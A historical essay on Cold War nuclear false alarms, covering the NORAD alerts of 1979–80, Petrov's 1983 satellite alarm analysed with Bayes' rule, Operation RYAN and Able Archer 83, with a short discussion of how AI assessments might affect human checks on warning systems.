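### The night call to Brzezinski

The most repeated story about 9 November comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later CIA director and defence secretary. In his version, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call the president, Odom phoned a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no attack.

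The hour given for Brzezinski's call does not fit 9 November, when the alarm came at the start of the working day. Brzezinski himself dated the call to 19 November in an interview reported in WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. When Senator Hart later asked why nobody had told the president, the NORAD officers briefing him said they had thought the alarm very probably false almost from the outset.

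Two other nights fit parts of the story. The Pentagon phoned Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after the Mount Hebo radar reported a missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". But that alarm concerned a single missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) also told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have opened a different call, which would have included him. The alarm of 3 June 1980 is a closer match. It came before half past two in the morning, the reported number of missiles jumped from 200 to over 2,000, and Odom listened to the conference, which he called "eerie". But the memos about that night do not mention a call to Brzezinski. Gates may have given the wrong date for a real call, or someone's memory may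 have merged several alarms. Either way, the story is poor evidence of what happened on 9 November.

On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a message calling the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and complaining of reports that neither Carter nor his defence secretary had known of it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet concern was reasonable and was disturbed by American "complacency" about false alerts.

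Whatever Brezhnev's motives, the fighters and the command aircraft had really taken off. A Soviet officer could have detected these preparations without knowing the reason for them. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might react to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had the same safeguards.

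### The alarms of June 1980

*False Missile Alert* (Defense Department, 1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents within ten days. The memo and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military chronology of the events, show how much the screens differed.

| Date | NORAD | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | No missiles | 2,020, for six seconds | No missiles | 9,000, briefly |
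| 3 June | No missiles | 2, then 200 from submarines; later 2,020 land-based | 200 from submarines, then 220 land-based | No missiles |
| 6 June | No missiles | 2,000 land-based | 6 | 2,020 |

Nobody acted on the 28 May display, which vanished almost at once, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later the number jumped. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, within two minutes of the first missiles appearing on the screen. When the screen cleared, SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

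SAC's screen then began to show 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the alarm began, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a display conference, and shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post was by then convinced the data were wrong. Even so, about ten minutes after the display conference began, the duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference. The senators explain that he wanted to end the incident formally and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

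The US Pacific Command's emergency command aircraft took off because a threat assessment conference had begun. It stayed up for several hours, although NORAD had already judged the warning false. The president's emergency aircraft had taxied into position for take-off earlier in the alarm, according to a White House fact sheet posted by the National Security Archive, and a senior watch officer held it there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

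NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, the false numbers came back. Technicians had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it failed. SAC sounded the alarm again and crews started their engines. This time the Pentagon opened a display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended about two minutes later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's emergency aircraft did not move. SAC kept its crews on alert until seventeen minutes after the first display, well after NORAD had rejected the warning.

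Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The failing chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos, in different places for different command posts.

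The diagnosis is probably right, but stray twos do not explain a display of 6 missiles or of 9,000. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again under test, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Why the disagreement mattered

All four command posts received data directly from the warning satellites and from Pave Paws, the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars, including the northern ones that would track land-based missiles, went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. SAC could therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles for itself. When its screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, it could look for launches in the satellite data but had to ask NORAD what the northern radars had detected.

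NORAD had data from every sensor but could not see the messages it was sending, because its own display received information by a route that bypassed the faulty device. SAC had received a false warning but had only some of the evidence against it, so SAC and NORAD needed a telephone call to compare what each could see.

Hart and Goldwater's interviews give three reasons why officers rejected the June data: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts had different numbers. The differences between command posts also helped to locate the fault. Command posts that receive the same report should show much the same thing, so if they differ, the fault is probably after the point where the messages separate, which in June was on NORAD's outgoing lines.

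On 9 November, officers had no such clue from the numbers. Wright points out that the same attack appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. The simulation had entered the system before the messages went out, and every screen repeated the same error. Additional screens added no evidence because they all depended on one computer, but officers could easily have taken matching reports from several headquarters as confirmation.

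The direct sensor data exposed the simulation because they came by a different route. This protection is weaker when false data enter closer to the sensors than NORAD's computer, as they did in the March tests at a radar site and a satellite ground station. If a convincing simulated mass attack had entered there without notice, it might have reached both the processed displays and the direct feeds. Officers would then have had to rely on one type of sensor contradicting another, or on someone telling them that a test was in progress.

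Disagreement between screens can also mislead. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, and warned that their assessments of a real attack might differ and cause momentary confusion about its size. Officers who had learned from June 1980 that conflicting screens meant a fault could then be slow to believe a real warning. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry, that a real attack might begin while staff were still tracing stray data. Conflicting screens are a good reason to check the sensors, but they are not enough on their own to show that a warning is false.

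### What changed afterwards

NORAD made its most direct repair to the messages, replacing the mock attack report full of zeros with a separate format that only confirmed that the line was working. It added error checks and a program that tracked each message through preparation to check that the output matched the input. A new display in its command post showed what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded there whenever NORAD sent a real warning message. A secure telephone connection called Voice Tell linked the command centres so that staff could correct a false display at once.

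The Air Force built the separate test facility that NORAD had wanted before November 1979. It began operating on 29 September 1980, away from the live system in Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater report that once senior officials recognised the need, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in less than two months. The wider upgrade of NORAD's computers, begun in 1968, had gone much more slowly. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO blamed poor management and the attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the task. Hart and Goldwater complained that the Pentagon had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers.

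The rule for the bombers was a harder choice. Until June, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained to Carter that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to get those on the ground ready at the first warning, however doubtful, or risk losing them. Missiles from submarines close to the coast would leave very little time.

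Under the new rule, the duty officer would usually compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's report first. According to Budura's chronology, SAC would not change its bombers' readiness until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the system, or direct sensor data supported the warning. The rule reduced false starts but would slightly delay the response to a real attack. Crews could reverse the earlier order by shutting down their engines, but the preparations might still have looked threatening from outside.

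Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the command that judged whether an attack was under way separate from the command that would respond. None of the officers they asked disagreed, though they noted that hardly anyone had studied the question. The events of June 1980 offer some support for the recommendation, since SAC was preparing its forces while NORAD, which had no bombers to protect, kept reporting that it saw nothing.

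The repairs did not end false alarms. Brown warned Carter in July 1980 to expect another false alarm from an unrelated fault, and the GAO testified in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

### Podvig's argument about AI

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the June alarms and used them to question how reassuring it is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in decisions on nuclear use. He points out that the officers had sensor data showing no attack but still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. He sees no good explanation for raising the 3 June call to a threat assessment conference, or for sending crews to their bombers on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors.

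Podvig thinks the officers' checklists prevailed too easily. The lists had no step for a person who distrusted the machine but could not say why it was malfunctioning. The procedures also assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and he argues that the same assumption would influence the judgement meant to correct them. He then imagines replacing the numbers with an AI system's assessment. A call to NORAD might not resolve doubts about that assessment if nobody there knew how the system had reached it. Podvig considers the design of the network and the assumptions behind it more important than whether the technology is AI.

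Officials drew nearly the opposite lesson. Brown told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, and Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irreversible step. The records support them on the outcome, but also suggest that Podvig overstates how far officers believed the numbers, since SAC's rule required it to start engines even when it doubted the data. This strengthens his point about procedure, however, because on 6 June the crews ran to their aircraft in response to a warning that few people in the chain can have believed.

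The June 1980 error was easy to recognise because random twos looked little like a real attack. An AI system that summarised the evidence in clear prose could be wrong but still coherent, which would make its mistakes more like the simulation of 9 November 1979. If every command post received the same summary, officers could also no longer catch an error by noticing that their screens disagreed. In 1980, NORAD could answer SAC's question because its staff received the sensor data by a route that bypassed the faulty device. An officer who doubted an AI assessment would need to call someone who could see the sensor data without relying on the same software.

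## Petrov in 1983, and how context changes the meaning of an alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer showed that the United States had fired a missile and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded again. Reports of a third, fourth and fifth missile followed, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

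Petrov had much less independent data to check against a doubtful display than the NORAD officers had in 1979 and 1980. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), his crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. Other specialists on duty told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to go by the computer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) puts his time to decide at ten minutes. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. Thirty years later, he put the odds that night at 50-50.

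Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe at the time, viewing the American missile fields at a shallow angle along the edge of the Earth. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected far more infrared light than usual towards the satellite, leading the computer to count another missile as each new cloud reflected the sun.

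Forden and colleagues call the explanation that clouds caused the false alarm a "guess", though later accounts often report it as fact. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting, which is consistent with that explanation. The following year the Soviet Union apparently stationed a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so that glare could not affect both views.

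### What he knew beyond the screen

*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that Petrov's instructors had taught him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles. An attacker who fired only five would leave the Soviet Union with nearly all its weapons and a strong reason to use them. Petrov also thought a sudden attack was unlikely, despite the tensions that year.

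Petrov knew the warning system well enough to distrust it. He was deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms, and the military had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Chatham House reports that twelve of the system's satellites had already failed and that Petrov had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. The clarity of the alert therefore made him suspicious. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. An officer who knew less about the software would probably have taken the "highest" rating as a reason to trust the alert.

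Most accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing, but at that stage this should have reassured Petrov less than it seems. The radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which Forden and colleagues estimate would give at most fifteen minutes' warning. In the first half of a thirty-minute flight, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. The lack of detections became strong evidence only later, while Petrov was waiting to find out whether he was right.

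The satellite's own pictures could have helped sooner. Podvig writes that operators could look at them directly and that the pictures did not confirm the launch. Chatham House says bad weather prevented a visual check, in which case not seeing a missile meant little. Nearly all of this comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and his account of his reasons may have become neater over time.

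### How much depended on him

Petrov became known as the man who saved the world. His superiors probably already had the alarm, although the BBC describes him as deciding not to report the missiles to them. Podvig concludes that the alarm appears to have passed automatically up the whole chain, from the early-warning army's command post to that of the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had earlier thought this possible, because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If so, Petrov's contribution was to tell people who had already received the alarm that he believed it was false.

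Podvig also doubts that anyone would have launched missiles on a satellite alarm. In his account, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leaders sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire. They could wait because they planned to retaliate with whatever survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig thinks the worst outcome in 1983 would have been a preliminary command.

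Blair (2014) still held that Moscow had adopted launch on warning. Podvig replies that the Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, so leaders who waited for radar to confirm a satellite alarm would have had very little time left. This makes launch on warning a poor plan for Moscow, but frightened leaders might still have tried it.

Two earlier false alarms support Podvig's view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and the warning system processed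 it as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the retaliation procedure.

Podvig found no evidence that senior officers were ready to treat the 1983 alarm as real. But he also describes the documentary record of Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so this lack of evidence counts for little. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react, and his report did push them towards the correct answer. He later received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed that the investigators wanted to blame a person to avoid admitting flaws in the hardware.

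### Bayes' rule and the five missiles

Petrov had to weigh a strong alarm against background knowledge that made it hard to believe. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the right way to combine them. In its odds form, it reads:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability assigned to an attack before considering the sensor data, and it sets the starting odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of three in four. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. For an alarm, this is the probability of detecting a real attack divided by the probability of a false alarm. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

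Engineers use the same arithmetic for ordinary radar. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes using the result of one measurement as the prior for the next, and notes that the need to assume an initial prior has been controversial. Choosing that prior is harder for nuclear attack, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate it.

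Suppose, for illustration, that in any ten-minute period a warning system has a 0.99 probability of detecting an attack if there is one, and a 1 in 10,000 probability of raising an alarm if there is none, or about one false alarm every ten weeks. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900.

A calm officer might put the prior probability of an attack at 1 in a million, which means about one attack every nineteen years and is already pessimistic for peacetime. The alarm raises the odds to about 0.0099, a probability of roughly 1 per cent. An officer who expects war within about a week would put the prior at 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would raise the odds to about 9.9, a probability of 91 per cent.

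Now suppose that seeing only five missiles is 100 times less likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. The worried officer divides the odds of an attack by 100 and gets a probability of about 9 per cent. The table also includes a case where the officer knows that the system is less reliable and gives a false alarm about once a week, or a 1 in 1,000 chance in any ten minutes.

| Evidence counted | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
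|---|---|---|
| Alarm, false-alarm probability 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| The same alarm, showing only five missiles | 0.01% | 9% |
| Alarm, false-alarm probability 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| The same alarm, showing only five missiles | 0.001% | 1% |

Petrov had two main reasons for doubting the alarm. His distrust of the system made the alarm weaker evidence of an attack, while the small number of missiles was itself evidence against one. Radar showing no missiles in the first few minutes would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, leaving the odds of an attack almost unchanged.

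The five launch warnings all came from the same satellite, and one patch of glare could explain all of them, so they did not amount to five independent alarms. If they had been independent, their combined likelihood ratio would have been 9,900 to the fifth power, enough to outweigh any prior an officer could reasonably hold. However, Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites matched the first, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection visible only from a particular angle.

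### When the context is wrong

In the example, changing the prior from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 raises the estimated probability of an attack from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the calm officer's estimate only to about 9 per cent. Beliefs about an adversary before an alarm can therefore matter more than the quality of the warning system.

Petrov's belief that an American attack would be massive helped him because it was, as far as anyone knows, true. Soviet leaders believed that the United States might be preparing a surprise first strike, which lay behind the KGB's Operation RYAN and the alarm over the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 that November. An officer who shared that belief would have started with a higher prior. If he also feared a small opening strike aimed at the leadership, five missiles would have looked much less odd, and he might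 have stayed close to 91 per cent. Petrov could not have checked either belief about American intent from his bunker.

Three weeks earlier, a mistaken belief of this kind had led to 269 deaths. On the night of 1 September, Soviet radar operators were tracking an American RC-135 surveillance plane near Kamchatka, where it was waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. A Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 had strayed off course, and when the two paths crossed on the radar, the operators lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner. They had good reason to expect an American military aircraft. Chatham House recounts that the Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the plane, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason to doubt what it was. He was ordered to fire. In Bayesian terms, the people in charge gave hardly any weight to evidence that the plane was an airliner.

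Podvig also describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as an error, although Podvig does not explain how. A quiet international situation may have helped. If so, more centres would probably have obeyed the same order during a crisis.

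Keeping officers ignorant of the wider situation would not remove the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability that an alarm is real without a prior. An officer who is told nothing will still have a prior, based on the news, training or the mood in the room. Without his background knowledge, Petrov would have had a computer reporting "highest" reliability and very little reason to doubt it.

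### Blair on warning in a crisis

Blair (1993) worried about how this reasoning would hold up in a crisis, when everyone's prior expectation of an attack rises at once. He argued in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that both superpowers had come to depend on launch on warning and on warning systems of questionable reliability, and that the risk of stumbling into war during a crisis was greater than most people recognised.

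Blair's evidence included how NORAD judged whether an attack was under way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, quote his finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. They liken the strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior. Blair saw a danger that high tension and one false sensor alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

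The illustrative numbers show why sources should not be weighted equally. If the prior probability of attack is 1 in a million, and a satellite and a radar each independently report an attack with a likelihood ratio of 9,900, the probability of attack rises to about 99 per cent. Alarming intelligence is weaker evidence than a radar report because tension is common without war. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American forces spent 30 days at raised alert and no attack came. If intelligence looks alarming before every real attack but also 2 per cent of the time in peace, its ratio is only 50. With intelligence in place of the radar, the probability of attack is about 33 per cent, but under the two-out-of-three rule NORAD would report high confidence in both cases.

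By Blair's account, the standard fell further in a crisis, when a positive report from one type of sensor was enough for high confidence. NORAD also feared that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so if it lost one to presumed hostile action, it would count the loss as a positive sign of attack. Read literally, these rules meant that an unexplained breakdown at a radar site during a crisis could have been enough for high confidence.

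The rules had some logic. An attack is more likely in a crisis, Bayes' rule requires less new evidence when the prior is higher, and an attacker might well begin by blinding the sensors. The problem is the size of the adjustment. Sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, so an outage is much weaker evidence of an attack than a detected missile. If the intelligence had already put the officers interpreting the outage on edge, they might also have been counting that intelligence twice.

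Russian procedures have had a partial parallel. According to descriptions cited by Barrett and colleagues, a satellite signal may matter less for activating the leaders' communications system once forces are on high alert. Radar data alone can then support a "missile attack" signal, though perhaps under stricter criteria.

Blair later applied the rules of inductive reasoning to intelligence in general, writing in an essay quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* that even analysts who follow those rules strictly typically need ten or twenty successive reviews before their perceptions match reality. The number might be so high because analysts can start out thinking the truth is very unlikely. If each review favours the truth by 2 to 1, it takes about ten to move from 1 in 1,000 to even odds, and about twenty to do so from 1 in a million. An analyst studying a weapons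 programme may have months for these reviews, but a warning crew has only minutes, so it has to rely heavily on the prior it brought on shift.

### Attempts to estimate the risk

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the risk of an accidental attack. Assuming that both sides would launch on warning, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which Podvig disputes for the Soviet Union. It also assumes that leaders would act on the alarm, whereas every known false alarm has ended with someone rejecting it.

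But those rejections mostly happened in calmer conditions. In *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, Blair and Steinbruner (1991) objected that safety standards for unlikely disasters had been applied only to peacetime nuclear operations, not to an advanced crisis.

Barrett and colleagues deal with this by estimating the risk separately for calm periods and crises, though they had little evidence for either. They found only one calm-period case of a mistaken warning serious enough to reach leaders, in 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and leaders did not launch a strike. Their formula for calm periods gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch after such a warning. They found no case at all in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one in two. They estimate that Russian leaders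 warned of missiles from nearby submarines would most likely have effectively zero minutes to decide, which would leave no time to weigh context.

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study summarised by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, addresses the same weakness. It notes that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence is so limited, and considers how a prudent decision-maker should treat that uncertainty when a mistake could start a nuclear war. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) adds timing by modelling an analyst who receives signals over time and must decide when to alert a leader. The analyst balances the risk of a false alert against that of a missed one, allowing for how long the response will take. The paper's example is the days before Pearl Harbor, when waiting for more evidence was the more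 harmful error.

All these models need a numerical prior, and intelligence analysts seldom supply one. Zlotnick noted in the CIA paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that analysts hedge their conclusions with phrases such as "very likely", "possibly" and "better than even chance". If two officers were told that an attack was possible, one could reasonably take this to mean 1 in a million and the other 1 in 1,000. The first would conclude that the alarm in the worked example was almost certainly false, and the second that it was probably real.

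## Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

Petrov had a few minutes in September 1983 to judge how likely an American attack was. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, had by then spent two years on the same question. Its programme, Operation RYAN, sent officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. The KGB wanted strategic warning, which Petrov's satellites could not give. RYAN comes from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents call the programme VRYAN, which adds a word for "sudden".

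Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the task in two secret speeches in March and May 1981. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, attended the second. The National Security Archive (2018) published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", and that he wanted concrete details because a general picture was no longer enough. The Archive notes that there was no evidence NATO intended to strike first.

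The CIA (1997) traces the fear partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, but Soviet planners also had more recent reasons. The fullest American study is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed intelligence work for the White House. It describes Soviet nuclear forces as badly exposed to a surprise attack. No bombers stood on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of missile submarines were normally at sea. If time was short, perhaps only the general secretary could order a launch, and three holders of that post died between 1982 and 1985. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. The United States put the missile's range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet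 specialists put it at 2,500.

### Collecting signs

Andropov set up an institute inside the KGB to run the programme. Its staff asked for more time, but he wanted the first instructions ready by November 1981, and some officers thought the haste produced badly conceived questions. The KGB asked for NATO's war plans and details of President Reagan's airborne headquarters, and asked officers to watch the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. In February 1983 it sent its stations in Western countries a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, which included finding out where government leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing.

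The Archive thinks many of the RYAN indicators would have been very poor, though others, such as activity at missile depots, might have been good. Blood stocks rise and fall for many reasons, and no one had observed how they change before a nuclear war, so no one could estimate a likelihood ratio for them.

A more serious flaw in the instructions was that an accurate report of a routine NATO exercise would count as a sign of attack. KGB headquarters told its officers that the West would probably attack under cover of manoeuvres or training, and that NATO's "nuclear consultations" were probably part of the immediate preparation for an attack. NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons every autumn, so its routine exercises fitted this description. Moscow had some reason to suspect exercises, since Soviet war plans had long included a pre-emptive attack launched from one. But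 this suspicion meant that knowing NATO was holding an exercise gave Moscow little reassurance.

Many of the people collecting the signs did not believe the theory. According to the Advisory Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN at the KGB's London station thought a surprise attack was imminent. Two of them told the station chief that Moscow was wrong, and thought their own station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports about Western military preparations to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later told his debriefers that the station had ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. He said that in the summer of 1983 it sent reports that might have fed the hysteria.

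Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, which the KGB had never required before. In principle these reports could have helped, because an officer could have written that he had seen no preparations for war. But headquarters had already told the stations that the United States was preparing for war, so officers had little incentive to write this. Officers in London apparently reported the signs to Moscow but not their doubts. Like the matching American screens of November 1979, reports from several capitals could easily have passed for independent confirmation in Moscow, although the stations were all answering the same list of questions.

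Soviet-allied intelligence services added to the reports. Andropov visited Prague to complain about Czechoslovakia's weak response, and the Czechoslovak interior minister then told his leaders that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later. American agencies also contributed unintentionally. The FBI noted that agencies running double agents against the Soviet Union had sometimes given the agents material that could suggest the United States was preparing a pre-emptive strike.

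Some of the signs reflected real American pressure. During a large Pacific exercise in spring 1983, US Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. A declassified American history of signals intelligence, which the Archive quotes, describes such operations as "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". A collector who reported them as evidence of a plan for war was right that they were hostile but wrong about the plan.

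In a 1984 note, Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, raised "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators and asked for constant assessments of whether events really amounted to a crisis. In effect, he wanted someone to judge the whole situation separately from the list of indicators.

### The computer model

The KGB also tried to measure the danger with a computer model, which American intelligence learned about in 1987. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not otherwise assess the balance between the superpowers.

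The model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements, covering military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The board did not know the individual elements or their weights.

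The program reduced all this to one number, Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The experts considered the country safe at 60 and wanted 70 for a comfortable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A passage in the board's report, its source redacted, adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no evidence of any plan to do so, and could not tell how much the monthly reports influenced the Politburo. It suspected that the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, would have found a numerical answer persuasive.

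The model measured strength, and the KGB's analysts inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. Nothing in the database could test that assumption, however often the staff updated the data. The inputs also included the Soviet Union's own economy, so the score could have fallen because Soviet industry was stagnating, without any change in American policy. A Politburo member would still have read the score of 45 as a growing threat from Washington. Software that infers an adversary's intent today needs a similar assumption, and a precise output can make that assumption hard to notice.

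The model may have mattered less than this description suggests. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, telling East German colleagues in October 1983 that a research institute was working on RYAN and that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". In 1986, Warsaw Pact intelligence officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement. This is hard to reconcile with a model whose reports had gone to the Politburo every month for years. Kryuchkov may have been talking about a different part of the programme, but the published records do not show whether he was.

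### What NATO rehearsed

Each autumn NATO held a series of large manoeuvres in Europe called Autumn Forge. The series ended with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, mostly by exchanging messages and without moving armies. In the 1983 script, a war that began in Yemen spread to Europe, Soviet troops entered West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Warsaw Pact capitals, followed by a larger salvo.

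That year's version was more realistic than earlier ones. A British summary in the State Department's document collection *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* describes the changes. NATO had substantially revised its message formats and its procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to lower units. The simulated forces had started previous exercises at General Alert, but in 1983 they moved from normal readiness through each stage of alert. A Soviet listener would expect to hear that sequence before a real attack.

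The British called Able Archer 83 purely a command post exercise, but the Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had also practised handling nuclear warheads, taxiing out of their hangars carrying realistic dummies. Sources give the exercise's start date as 2, 3 or 7 November. The table combines the board's account with the official collection.

| Date in 1983 | NATO | Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces | American intelligence |
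|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Preparing | Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish units have orders to concentrate on the exercise | Has noticed that Soviet listening units stayed in the field after Autumn Forge |
| 2 November | Exercise begins, by the British dates | In the evening, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on heightened alert | No report yet |
| 3–4 November | Script reaches State Orange, a high alert state | Units facing central Europe stop flying, except for intelligence flights | Reports the East German alert late on 4 November |
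| 5–7 November | Exercise continues | Flying remains suspended | Explains the lack of flying by the weekend and the 7 November holiday |
| 8–9 November | Exercise continues | Moscow tells KGB stations in Western Europe to report on American bases and look for signs of attack | Photographs fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, and warning staff raise an indicator |
| 11 November | Exercise ends | Alert ends and training flights resume | Regards the Soviet reaction as unusual but not militarily significant |
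| 2 December | – | – | Reports that the Soviet air army in Poland had also been on alert |

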